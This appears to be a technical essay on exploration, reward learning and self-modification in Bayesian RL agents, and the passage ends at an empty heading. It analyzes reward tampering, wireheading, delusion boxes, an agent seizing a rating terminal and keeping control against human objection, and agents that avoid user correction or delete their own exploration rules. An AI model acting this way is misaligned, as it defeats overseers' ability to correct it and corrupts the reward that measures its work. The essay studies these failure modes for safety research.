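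Riggable processes have a worse flaw, called sacrificing reward with certainty. Suppose that consulting the adviser who always names the first hypothesis lowers the agent's score by 1. The agent still consults this adviser and takes A, for a score of 9, which beats the 8.5 it would get from honest advice with no deduction. But taking A without asking anybody would have earned it 1 more under either hypothesis. An agent with an unriggable process never does this. For every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the agent do it, so a riggable process that seems harmless with one set of rewards can fail with another.

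The agents in the paper's experiments learned by trial and error in the grid with the money and the stethoscope, and the mother's answer was stipulated to give the correct reward function. When the agent knew in advance that the mother would say banker, it still asked her before collecting the money, and scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. When it knew that both parents would say doctor, it avoided asking and went for the money. This scored 4.9 by its own measure, because it still gave the banker function a probability of 1/2, but −0.1 by the correct function. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father because he was closer. It then averaged 5.2 by its own measure but 2.45 by the correct function, while an agent that could learn only from the mother got 5.0.

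That last agent used the authors' remedy, which makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the correct reward function is defined as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. The authors compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what the message would otherwise have been.

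The remedy has a drawback that bears directly on the off switch. According to the paper, a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Carey's examples show how much harm an error at that stage can do, so a designer may have to choose between a process the agent can't manipulate and one that people can still correct.

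### A constraint on value reinforcement learning

Rewards from people raise the same problem as advice. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further constraint, an agent that treats rewards as evidence still values every action by the reward it expects to see, exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner would. It therefore has just as much reason to tamper with its reward sensor, which they call wireheading.

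The constraint they add compares two predictions. Let W(r | s) be the probability that the agent will see reward r in state s, according to its world model. Let T(r | s) be the probability that state s is truly worth r, according to its prior over utility functions. The agent may take an action only if

W(r | s) = T(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to.

The adviser example also works with a reward sensor in place of the adviser. If the agent takes A with the sensor working, it assigns probability 0.5 to seeing 10 and probability 0.5 to A truly being worth 10. The two probabilities match, so the constraint allows the action. If the agent first jams the sensor so that it always reads 10, W is 1 while T is still 0.5, and the constraint forbids the action. An unconstrained agent would jam the sensor, conclude from the reading that the first hypothesis was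 true, and count its reward as 10.

Everitt and Hutter prove that under the constraint, the value of an action is the mixture reward of the states it leads to. This value doesn't depend on the sensor's reading, so the agent gains nothing by faking the reading, though it can still learn from real ones. In their analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't make you more confident that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Faking a reading is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. With this method, the designer also avoids having to list the forms that tampering might take.

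The constraint removes the incentive to fake evidence, but it doesn't require evidence to be real. Suppose the agent replaces the sensor with a coin toss that shows 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both predictions are then 0.5, so the action is allowed. The agent has no particular reason to do this unless, for example, the coin uses fewer resources than the sensor. The equality must also hold exactly, so a slight mismatch between the agent's two sets of probabilities would rule out harmless actions. Everitt and Hutter say that how to robustly specify a prior that matches the world model is an open question. Their proof covers a single action and a single reward, and it assumes that the agent can't edit its beliefs directly.

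### Testing where reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent's evidence about its goal is ambiguous in a way that good behaviour never resolves. When people send a high reward because something about the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward, and they argue that no observation can refute that conclusion. A sufficiently capable agent would then have a reason to find out which explanation is right.

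This is a problem about the value of information, and we can put numbers on it. Suppose people rate an agent's work by typing a number into a terminal. On the intended hypothesis, its goal is the good work that the ratings measure. On the signal hypothesis, its goal is the number that arrives. Doing the job earns 6 per round on either hypothesis. Taking over the terminal and typing 10 earns 10 per round on the signal hypothesis and nothing on the intended one. Over n rounds, an agent that gives the signal hypothesis a probability of q should spend the first round on a test if

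10nq + 6(n − 1)(1 − q) > 6n,

which means that q must be above 6/(4n + 6). Over 100 rounds, a probability of 1.5% is enough.

The test can have only one result, because the agent's reward is whatever number is typed into the terminal, and the agent typed it. An agent that was 98% confident in the intended hypothesis will abandon it after one round and keep control of the terminal from then on. By the designer's standards, the agent ran a sensible experiment but learned the wrong goal from it.

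For this to happen, the agent must be able to think of the signal hypothesis, and its prior must not favour the intended one too heavily. It must also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of experiments, and the drawbacks of the test must be small. Finally, the agent must be able to take control of the reward and keep that control when people object. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* reports the paper's assumption that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win. An agent with very few available actions may be unable to take control. Cohen and Hutter concluded from the argument, in an article for The Decoder, that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

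Several of these conditions can be disputed. If people are watching the terminal and will shut the agent down for touching it, the test would risk the agent's future reward. A prior that strongly favoured the intended hypothesis would also prevent the test, though over 10,000 rounds it would have to put the signal hypothesis below about 0.015%. An agent that cares only about the present round should intervene only if q is above 60%. The paper discusses this kind of myopia as one possible remedy, along with imitation learning, risk aversion and others, but raises concerns about all of them. One drawback of myopia is that the agent also has no reason to explore for anybody's benefit.

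Treating the reward as evidence, as Everitt and Hutter do, doesn't remove the ambiguity either. "A high number on the terminal" can be one of the candidate utility functions, and no rating that people send through the terminal will count against it, so the prior has to exclude that candidate or make it very improbable.

A more basic objection, discussed in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, is that a trained system may not be trying to get reward. Training uses reward to strengthen whatever behaviour came before it. The resulting system might care about the work, the praise or something else, much as evolution selected people for having descendants without making this their main aim. If so, it may have no interest in finding out what its reward signal measures. Cohen and colleagues' argument is about an agent that forms hypotheses about its goal from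 reward data and plans to maximise whatever it concludes that goal is. The argument applies to a trained system only to the extent that training produces such an agent.

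## What changes when the agent can rewrite its own world model?

An agent that takes over a rating terminal still follows Bayes' rule. It types a number, sees the number arrive and updates on what it saw. An agent that can edit its own program can set its probability for the most favorable reward hypothesis to 1 without observing anything. The equation for V(b) doesn't cover these edits, because beliefs in it change only when an observation arrives. If we allow such edits, the value of exploring depends on whether the agent scores its future with its current model or with the model it will have after the edit.

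### Inputs, beliefs and utility functions

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent as a policy that maximises expected utility, given a belief distribution and a utility function. When the agent is part of its environment, its actions can change its later policy both directly and through what it observes.

Suppose the agent in the running example wants to see a reward of 10. It can change its inputs, such as by jamming the display at 10. If its world model includes the jam, it knows the reading is not evidence about A, so its probability for the first hypothesis stays at 0.5. It can instead change its beliefs by raising that probability to 1. Or it can change its utility function by replacing both reward hypotheses with a function that gives 10 to everything. It can then remain just as unsure which hypothesis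 was true, because the answer no longer affects its score.

After any of these changes, the agent may take A and record a 10, even though A yields only 5 on average. But each change needs its own safeguard. For example, the constraint in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* removes the incentive to jam the display but doesn't protect the agent's beliefs.

### Which model scores the future?

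Let P be the agent's present probabilities and P′ the edited ones, and let a′ be the option the agent will choose once it holds P′. The agent can predict a′ correctly and still score it in two ways:

score by the edited model = Σₛ P′(s) · U(a′, s)

score by the present model = Σₛ P(s) · U(a′, s).

If the edit makes the agent certain of the first hypothesis, a′ is A, which is worth 10 under the edited model. A perfect test also leads to a reward of 10, minus any reward lost by running it, so the edit scores higher unless running the test loses nothing. Under the present model, the edit is worth 5, which is less than the 6 from C, and the test's value is still 4.

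Under the agent's current model, an edit like this one, which ignores the evidence, can never score higher than the best option available now, because the agent could already choose whatever option the edit leads to. A test is valuable because it lets the agent choose A when A is better and B when B is better, whereas the edit makes it choose A in both cases.

The edited model has no such limit. If the agent can add new hypotheses to its model, it can adopt one under which C gives a reward of a million. No real discovery could then match that, because a true answer can lead to a reward of at most 10.

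An agent could end up using the edited model simply because its planner is programmed to estimate the reward at each future step with whichever world model it expects to have installed then. The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a different design, in which the agent learns desires for things in its world model and ranks plans by its present desires. A separate process adjusts those desires only when a reward differs from what the agent predicted. Suppose the agent has learned that candy predicts a certain reward, and then discovers that some signal in its own brain predicts the same reward. It won't automatically want the signal, because it already predicted the reward correctly and so its desires aren't adjusted. The post acknowledges that the agent may still develop a weak desire for reward itself. The post's argument concerns reward signals, but a planner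 that ranks plans by its present desires and predictions would also reject the edit to the first hypothesis.

### The delusion box

A thought experiment from 2011 shows that scoring by the present model doesn't help with every kind of tampering. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau place a delusion box between an AIXI-like agent and the world. One part of each action acts on the world, and the other is a program that converts the world's real output into what the agent will observe. At the start, the program passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would reprogram the box, and they offer arguments rather than full proofs.

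A reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1, even before it is sure that the box exists. If the agent thinks the box exists with probability P, using it is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), where r̄ is the average reward the agent can earn without the box. The agent therefore uses the box once P is above 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. If it can earn 6 out of a possible 10 without the box, r̄ is 0.6 and this threshold is about 0.71.

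A goal-seeking agent gets a single reward when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the reward halves with each step of delay. It therefore programs the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If this takes 3 steps and the real task takes 10, using the box is worthwhile when P is above 2⁻⁷ (about 0.8%). A prediction-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 for every observation it predicts correctly, so it uses the box to give itself observations that are easy to predict.

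The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the probability that its prior gives to everything it has observed. An improbable history has ruled out many possible environments. Ten yes-or-no observations of the real world, each with equally likely answers, lower ρ(h) by a factor of 1,024. Observations the agent wrote itself rule out nothing, because every environment with a delusion box would have produced them. The agent may try the box to find out how it works, but Ring and Orseau argue that it won't use the box consistently.

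When the reinforcement-learning agent uses the box, its present model correctly predicts that it will observe a reward of 1, and its present utility function measures observed reward. Ring and Orseau note that even a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial, would not prevent this. A better way of scoring plans can't fix the problem, because the fault is in defining the utility function on observations.

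The box also changes what is worth exploring. The reinforcement-learning agent has to overwrite only the reward, so it can still observe everything else. The other two agents that use the box must overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see the real environment. In the second half of the paper, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code. An agent with a delusion box then gets maximum reward for as long as its code survives. Ring and Orseau argue that, under simplifying conditions, the best behaviour for this agent is the same as for one that wants only to survive. In the running example, this agent would give up nothing to learn whether A or B yields 10, but it might give up a lot to learn whether somebody is about to unplug it.

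If an action appears to delete a survival agent's code for one step and then restore it, Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will eventually stop trying the action for good, so it will never find out if the action later becomes harmless.

### Three ways to value a self-modification

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can change themselves but do not change their inputs. Each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use next. The paper compares three value functions.

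| Value function | Utility function that judges the future | Policy the agent expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Present or future | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The present one | Present | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | Future | Makes only harmless changes |

A hedonistic agent installs a utility function that gives the highest possible score to everything. In one example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it enter a command instead of a move, and uses the command to set its utility to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees a total discounted utility of 10, the most any policy could achieve.

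An ignorant agent assumes that it will keep following its present policy whatever modification it makes. Every modification therefore looks equally good, and the agent may damage itself by accident. If it has just learned that taking A yields a reward of 10, it is still as willing to install the policy "always take B" as to leave its policy unchanged.

A realistic agent predicts what its modified self will do and judges the results by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function. The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would do worse after some possible observation. The original policy would do at least as well after every observation and better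 after that one. The agent's belief gives every observation a positive probability, so keeping the original policy has a strictly higher expected value, and the agent rejects the new one. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a new policy may still prescribe bad actions in situations the agent will never reach.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and that its belief and utility functions are *modification-independent*, meaning that neither depends on which modifications the agent has made. Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence mainly a technical assumption, and think it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. But under this assumption, the agent in their model can replace its policy or utility function while its belief stays fixed. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With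 the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) keeps the same assumption for agents that make mistakes.

The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover edits to beliefs, but we can extend it part of the way. If utility depends only on what happens in the world, a belief edit matters only through what the agent does afterwards, so we can treat it as a switch to the policy that is best under the edited belief. A realistic agent that scores this switch by its original belief will make it only if the new policy does just as well. It would reject the edit to the first hypothesis, which leads it to choose A for 5 when C gives 6. The theorem doesn't protect an agent that scores the switch by the edited belief. Such an agent resembles the hedonistic one, and would most like to believe that everything it does brings maximum reward. We derived both conclusions from the definitions, and neither is a theorem in the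 paper.

### When a realistic agent stops learning

Everitt and colleagues warn that realistic agents may remove any exploration that lowers their expected utility. Suppose that designers worried about a bad prior make the agent in the running example choose at random in one round out of ten. Once the agent knows that A gives a reward of 10, a random choice averages 5.33. The rule then lowers its average reward by about 0.47 per round, so it has a reason to delete the rule. An agent with a dogmatic prior has a stronger reason. If it gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that anything except C destroys all reward, it will see random choices as a severe risk and delete the rule, even though the rule is the only part of its program that could have shown it was wrong.

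A realistic agent may also resist learning its reward function if learning overwrites its utility function. Suppose its present utility function is the mixture reward, which gives 5 to A, 5 to B and 6 to C. A free perfect test will replace this function with the true one, after which the agent will take A or B. Either is worth 5 under the present function, 1 less than C, so the agent would give up as much as 1 to avoid the test. An agent that is uncertain about a fixed true reward function would give up as much as 4 to take it, even though the two agents make the same choice when there is nothing to learn.

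Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the mistake, and two other squares let the agent flip the reward settings itself. The paper compares five agent designs.

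- A standard reinforcement learner changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both earn reward, then collects both.
- An agent that scores the future by its present reward function, and foresees how a correction would change its behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that also uses its present reward function, but plans as if it would never change, has no reason to avoid the user. It receives the correction and collects diamonds.
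- An agent that treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended reward visits the user as soon as possible, if it knows that the correction is trustworthy.
- An agent that optimises the reward function it would have had under a default policy of visiting the user collects diamonds, once it has learned how the user makes corrections.

Only the last two designs give the agent a reason to seek information about its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the agent's only motive for influencing the user's corrections is to make them more informative. But they point out that this motive might lead the agent to forcefully interrogate the user.

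Modification independence requires that a reward function not affect the world directly, that it carry no information about how the world will respond, and that the reward it assigns to a state of the world not depend on the function's own settings. These conditions can fail in practice. For example, if other agents can read the function, changing it might persuade them to cooperate. Likewise, an agent whose rivals can inspect its world model may gain a real advantage by editing it.

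### Computing utility from the world model

If the delusion box is a problem because the utility function is defined on observations, one remedy is to define it on the agent's model of the world instead. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes that the agent first infer this model from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of the world in the model. He compares this to watching a film, where false observations change the viewer's ideas about the story but not about the real world.

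In one of his two examples, a variable in the environment is either true or false and is reset at random every four steps. At each step the agent guesses the variable's next value and scores 1 if it is right. It can watch the variable or use a delusion box to replace what it sees. If it watches, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it turns on the box, its model still contains the real variable, but the agent can't keep track of it and averages 0.5. It therefore leaves the box off, because seeing the true value raises its average score by 0.375.

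Hibbard says these examples don't prove that a broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves. The agent in his example needs to keep watching because the variable sometimes changes at random. In a deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model could predict everything without looking, so it would lose nothing by using the box. The designer also has to describe what matters before the agent has learned a model, and the description may match nothing in the model.

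Model-based utility solves the problem of false inputs but gives the agent more reason to alter the model itself. Suppose the agent in this example can edit its model to say that the variable is always true. The edited model predicts a score of 1 at every step, while the present model predicts 0.5. Hibbard's agent therefore also needs to score edits by its present model. Hibbard proves that an agent that does this, and changes its policy only for a strict improvement, will never change its policy.

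This result seems to prevent the agent from improving its predictions. Hibbard replies that an agent has to judge whether a new model is more accurate by comparing both models with its record of past actions and observations, as his agents already do. It can't judge this by using the old model to look ahead.

### When possible future edits make ignorance rational

An agent that scores edits correctly today may still expect that a fault or an intruder might later change its beliefs, or that a later version of itself might score edits differently. Good's theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalise on what it learns. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that no agent should be certain of this, since any physical system can malfunction. An agent that started out certain it would always conditionalise could also never come to doubt this by conditionalising, even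 on the news that it had just taken a drug that impairs its reasoning.

In Neth's example, Ann may bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. She would win $1 or lose $2, so the bet is worth −$0.50 on average and she would decline it. She can look at the first toss before deciding. The first toss is no evidence about the second, but with probability ε she will commit the gambler's fallacy, become 90% confident that the second toss will land the other way, and take the bet. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2, and she should refuse to look even though it is free.

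In a second example the coin has an unknown bias, so seeing the first toss helps Ann predict the second. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second is 2/3. A bet on heads that wins or loses $1 then has an expected value of 1/3 of a dollar, and a larger bet that wins $2 or loses $10 has an expected value of −$2. Ann will take the larger bet if she overreacts to the first toss and becomes more than 90% confident of heads. If she overreacts with probability ε, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, so she should refuse to look if ε is above 1/7.

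This holds even if Ann makes neither mistake, as long as she gives a positive probability to making one. Neth proves that for any agent that gives positive probability to failing to conditionalise, there is some decision for which it should refuse free information. The proof assumes that the agent's errors are unrelated to which option is in fact best, and under that assumption doubts about updating can never raise the value of information. This explains, for example, why an investor may avoid checking a portfolio every day for fear of reading too much into small movements.

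Now suppose the agent in the running example can take a free perfect test, but with probability q its later self will jump to the first hypothesis whatever the test shows. If it jumps, it takes A and averages 5. Otherwise it uses the result and gets 10. The test is therefore worth taking only if

10(1 − q) + 5q > 6,

which means that q must be below 0.8. For an 80% accurate test the limit is 2/3. If the later self would jump to whichever hypothesis the perfect test had refuted, the payoff after a jump would be 0 and the limit would fall to 0.4. This is the same as the limit for a test that may destroy all reward, because a jump to the false hypothesis is just as bad as a trap.

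Refusing the test helps only because the agent can take C immediately, before its beliefs change. If it has to wait, and the jump is equally likely with or without the test, it averages 6 − q without the test and 10 − 5q with it. The test therefore adds 4(1 − q), which is never negative. So the risk of an edit gives the agent a reason to avoid learning when learning would trigger the edit or delay a choice the agent could safely make now.

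### Would a curious agent erase what it knows?

A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for a delusion box, but if it can edit its beliefs, it could forget something in order to learn it again. Whether it would do so depends on how its utility function measures learning. The answers below are derived from the definitions above, not taken from any of these papers.

Suppose the agent's reward at each step is the information gained from its latest observation, measured against its beliefs just before. A perfect test in the running example yields one bit, and repeating it yields nothing. But if the agent can reset its probability to 0.5, the next test yields another bit. The agent would therefore erase what it learned after each test, collecting 10 bits in 20 steps from a question with a one-bit answer.

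Scoring by the present model wouldn't stop it, because that model correctly predicts that each payment will arrive. The problem is the utility function, which depends on beliefs that the agent can edit. Because the utility function isn't modification-independent, the theorem about realistic agents doesn't apply.

The problem gets worse if the agent is rewarded for information gain and any change in its probabilities counts, whatever the cause, because the agent is then also rewarded for forgetting. Lowering a probability from 0.99 to 0.5 counts as 2.33 bits by the usual formula, while relearning the answer with a 99% accurate test counts as only 0.92.

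Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has no incentive to erase its memory. Its utility depends on the probability that a fixed prior assigns to its whole history. The first result of the perfect test has a probability of 0.5, and every later result is certain given the first, so the history still has a probability of 0.5 after five tests. If each result counted as new information, the probability would be 1/32. Erasing its memory gains the agent nothing and uses up time in which it could learn something new. But this holds only if the utility is calculated from the real history. If the agent can edit the record used for that calculation, the problem returns.

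A designer can also penalize the agent for forgetting. The bonus that Lidayan and colleagues recommend, γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), does this if Φ is minus the agent's remaining uncertainty in bits. Erasing one bit then gives a bonus of −γ. Relearning it on the next step gives a bonus of 1, which is worth γ after discounting, so the two cancel.

### Exploration replaced, unchanged or avoided

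Now suppose the perfect test lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and the agent can also make itself certain of the first hypothesis with no direct loss of payoff. Three agents start with the same probabilities and reward hypotheses.

| Agent | Score of the edit | Score of the test | Score of C | Choice | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores by the edited model | 10 | 9 | 6 | Edit | 5 |
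| Scores by the present model and trusts its later self | 5 | 9 | 6 | Test | 9 |
| Scores by the present model and expects a jump with probability 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | 6 | C | 6 |

An agent that scores outcomes by its edited model will edit the model instead of exploring, because editing is an easier way to get a high score. An agent that trusts its later self values exploration exactly as much as it would if it couldn't edit the model. An agent that doesn't trust its later self to use the result well avoids exploring.

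Both agents decline the test, but they need different remedies. Reducing the penalty for testing would not make the agent that edits itself prefer the test, because even with no penalty the test only ties with the edit. The agent that fears a jump wants the information and would use it if it could protect its beliefs. It would give up as much as 3 to rule out the jump, the difference between the 9 it could then expect and the 6 it gets from C. If it can rewrite its own program, it may be able to prevent the jump by locking its updating rule before it runs the test.

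## How can improving a world model be told apart from self-deception?

An agent could guard against its own future edits by locking its whole world model, but this would also stop it from learning. If the agent in the two-round example tries A and can't change its probabilities afterwards, it expects 5 from the first round and then takes C for 6. That total of 11 is less than the 12 it would get from taking C twice, so exploring is no longer worthwhile. The agent needs a way to accept changes that make its model more accurate and reject changes that only make its prospects look better.

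The agent could use one of three tests for a change to its world model. It could require that it can't predict the direction of the change, that the change looks good according to its present model, or that the change improves its predictions of observations it did not choose. To compare these tests, suppose the agent faces many separate copies of the running example. The first hypothesis is true in half of them, and the agent starts each copy by giving that hypothesis a probability of 0.5.

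### Changes whose direction the agent can predict

An agent that conditionalises can't expect evidence to raise or lower its probabilities on average. An edit that makes it certain of the first hypothesis in every copy breaks this rule. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing the truth, so it works even for unsettled questions.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it to measure how language models reason. A second model read each piece of reasoning and estimated how confident the first model was before and after each step. They then fitted the line

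change in confidence = β₁ · (earlier confidence) + β₀ + error.

A Bayesian reasoner should have a β₁ of 0. A positive value means a model leaning towards an answer tends to lean further towards it as it reasons. With step-by-step reasoning, β₁ was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for questions about values. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the average.

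A positive β₁ doesn't prove self-deception, because if a model's first answers are too cautious, further thought should push them in the direction they already lean. He and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, since higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, but they found no such link when the models judged academic papers. Measurement noise can't easily explain a positive β₁, because it tends to lower β₁. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that noisy estimates of belief bias this kind of test. If the second model happens to rate the earlier confidence too high, the next change looks like a fall. When the noise has 5% of the variance of the true confidences, a perfect Bayesian would score about −0.05.

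The test misses an edit that tosses a coin to move the agent's probability from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, because the average is still 0.5. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes unpredictability as a necessary condition for Bayesian learning, and the coin toss shows that it isn't sufficient. A related test by Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they lose. If uncertainty is p(1 − p), the squared changes in a Bayesian's probability should, on average, add up to the lost uncertainty. An agent that goes from 0.5 to 1, returns to 0.5 by erasing what it learned, and then relearns it has 0.75 of movement for 0.25 of lost uncertainty, so it fails. The coin-toss edit still passes because both are 0.25.

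The rule can also reject a legitimate correction. For example, suppose a designer meant to type 0.5 but typed 0.999. Once the agent learns of the mistake, it knows which way the correction will go.

### Changes that look good to the present model

An agent that scores edits by its present model rejects the coin-toss edit, which would lead it to take A or B blindly for an average of 5 when C gives 6. But it also rejects the correction of the typing error. With the mistaken probability of 0.999, A looks worth 9.99, whereas after the correction the agent would take C for 6. It therefore keeps the error and goes on taking A, for a true average of 5.

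A model's confidence in its own methods is weak evidence that they work. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days for which they predict a 70% chance of rain. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) finds that every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run, yet fails to be in typical cases. The forecaster's own prior gives these failures a total probability of 0, so "typical" can't mean probable by that prior. The paper accepts that this hardly matters to a working statistician, but it matters more to an agent that uses its own confidence to decide which parts of itself to keep.

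### Predictions of observations the agent did not choose

An agent that picks its own observations can pick ones that are certain to confirm its predictions, as when it types a number into a terminal and then sees that number arrive. Suppose instead that somebody else takes A in every copy of the example and shows the agent the payoff. We can then grade the agent's predictions by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability it gave and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25.

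| Change to the probability of the first hypothesis | Direction unpredictable? | Expected payoff by the present model | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always raise it to 1 | No | 6 → 5 | 0.25 → 0.50 |
| Set it to 1 or 0 by a coin toss | Yes | 6 → 5 | 0.25 → 0.50 |
| Always raise it to 0.55 | No | 6 → 6 | 0.25 → 0.2525 |
| Conditionalise on an 80% accurate test | Yes | 6 → 8 | 0.25 → 0.16 |
| Correct a mistyped 0.999 to 0.5 | No | 9.99 → 6 | 0.50 → 0.25 |

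Only the prediction test gives the right answer in every row, but it needs many cases. The coin-toss edit has an even chance of being correct and scoring perfectly in a single copy, while its chance of a perfect score across 20 copies is about one in a million.

The prediction test fails when rewards are hidden. If both reward hypotheses predict the same observations, the agent can make itself certain of either one without making any prediction worse. An agent that can't see its reward is therefore least protected against self-deception about the reward function it is trying to learn. The test also can't correct a false fear that an action leads to a trap unless the agent sees what happens when someone else takes that action.

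### When every hypothesis is false

So far we have assumed that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, the video game player, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to understand. Emmy is smaller than that world and can't hold a complete and accurate model of it, so all her hypotheses may be false. Demski and Garrabrant note that, in that case, even if she conditionalises perfectly, her probabilities may swing back and forth forever, they may not be calibrated, and her estimates of hidden quantities may be bad.

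For example, suppose a coin is fair, but Emmy considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 100 tosses, it is not unusual for heads to lead tails by ten, which makes Emmy favour 70% by almost 4,800 to 1. Later, tails will lead by ten, and she will be just as sure of 30%.

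All three tests now mislead her or an observer.

- When Emmy gives 70% a probability of 0.9, the next toss will move this to about 0.95 or 0.79. Both are equally likely, so an observer who knows the coin is fair expects a fall to 0.87 and could accuse her of updating badly.
- Her present model approves of conditionalising, because it is certain that one of the two hypotheses is true.
- While she is nearly sure of either hypothesis, her Brier score is 0.29. If she had refused to learn, she would have kept predicting 50% and scored 0.25.

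Emmy still has one guarantee, which follows from an argument by Demski and Garrabrant. Her total loss, measured by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, is at most one bit more than the better hypothesis's. But each hypothesis loses about an eighth of a bit more per toss than predicting 50% would, so the guarantee doesn't help her much.

Emmy can still notice that something is wrong. If one of her hypotheses were true, the chance of going from 99% confidence in one to 99% confidence in the other would be at most about 1%. After two such reversals, she has good reason to doubt that any of them is true. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) develops a similar idea. It proves that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian expects their probabilities to concentrate quickly, and finds that the worst failures occur only when this doesn't happen.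 Its proposed repair, SafeBayes, works partly by checking whether the prior's assumptions hold for the data. An agent can use a check like this to detect that it needs a new hypothesis, but has to find that hypothesis some other way.

### Learning a new concept

Philosophers call the discovery of new possibilities "awareness growth". *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, distinguishes two kinds with the example of a person wondering which film a cinema is showing. At first the person considers only thrillers and comedies in French or German. Refinement splits these possibilities, as when the person realises that the language could be easy or difficult. If the person realises that the film could be a drama, that adds a new possibility, which is called expansion.

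Conditionalising can't handle either kind, because the agent had no earlier probability for an idea it had never considered. Richard Bradley, whom Steele and Stefánsson quote, proposed in 2017 that the agent should keep its old probabilities on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. This leads to a rule called Reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two old, incompatible possibilities the same. If the agent in the running example thinks of a third reward hypothesis and gives it 0.2, the other two should fall from 0.5 to 0.4 each.

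Steele and Stefánsson argue that this isn't a general requirement of rationality. In one of Anna Mahtani's counterexamples, you are about to see someone toss a fair ten pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you assign heads and a lion a probability of 0.5 each. If you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead, the lion should become less probable while heads stays at 0.5, which changes the ratio between them. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no clear boundary between the beliefs that a new concept affects and those it doesn't affect.

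Others have tried to keep part of the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that the agent must first revise the set of possibilities it considers, and only then ask how to extend its probabilities to them. Schipper (2025) considers an agent that is slightly unsure of its own prior. When it becomes aware of something new, it may switch to another prior, so it appears to break the rule even though it follows the rule when updating each candidate prior.

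Even where Reverse Bayesianism holds, it offers little protection against self-deception. The agent could invent a hypothesis under which C gives a reward of a million, assign it a probability of 0.99 and leave 0.005 for each of the others. The ratio between the old hypotheses would stay the same, as Reverse Bayesianism requires. The agent can't use its present model to evaluate the new hypothesis either, because that model has no probability for it.

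An agent that expects its awareness to grow can do a little better. London and Mohseni describe Steele and Stefánsson's principle of awareness reflection, which says that a present probability should equal the average of the probabilities the agent expects to have after its awareness grows. An agent that expects to find a third hypothesis should therefore give the first two less than 0.5 each. But it can't calculate a complete mixture reward, because it doesn't know A's payoff under a hypothesis it hasn't thought of. After the new concept arrives, the agent can at least test its predictions against visible payoffs, and the invented million would be disproved as soon as someone took C.

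### Agents that make mistakes when they modify themselves

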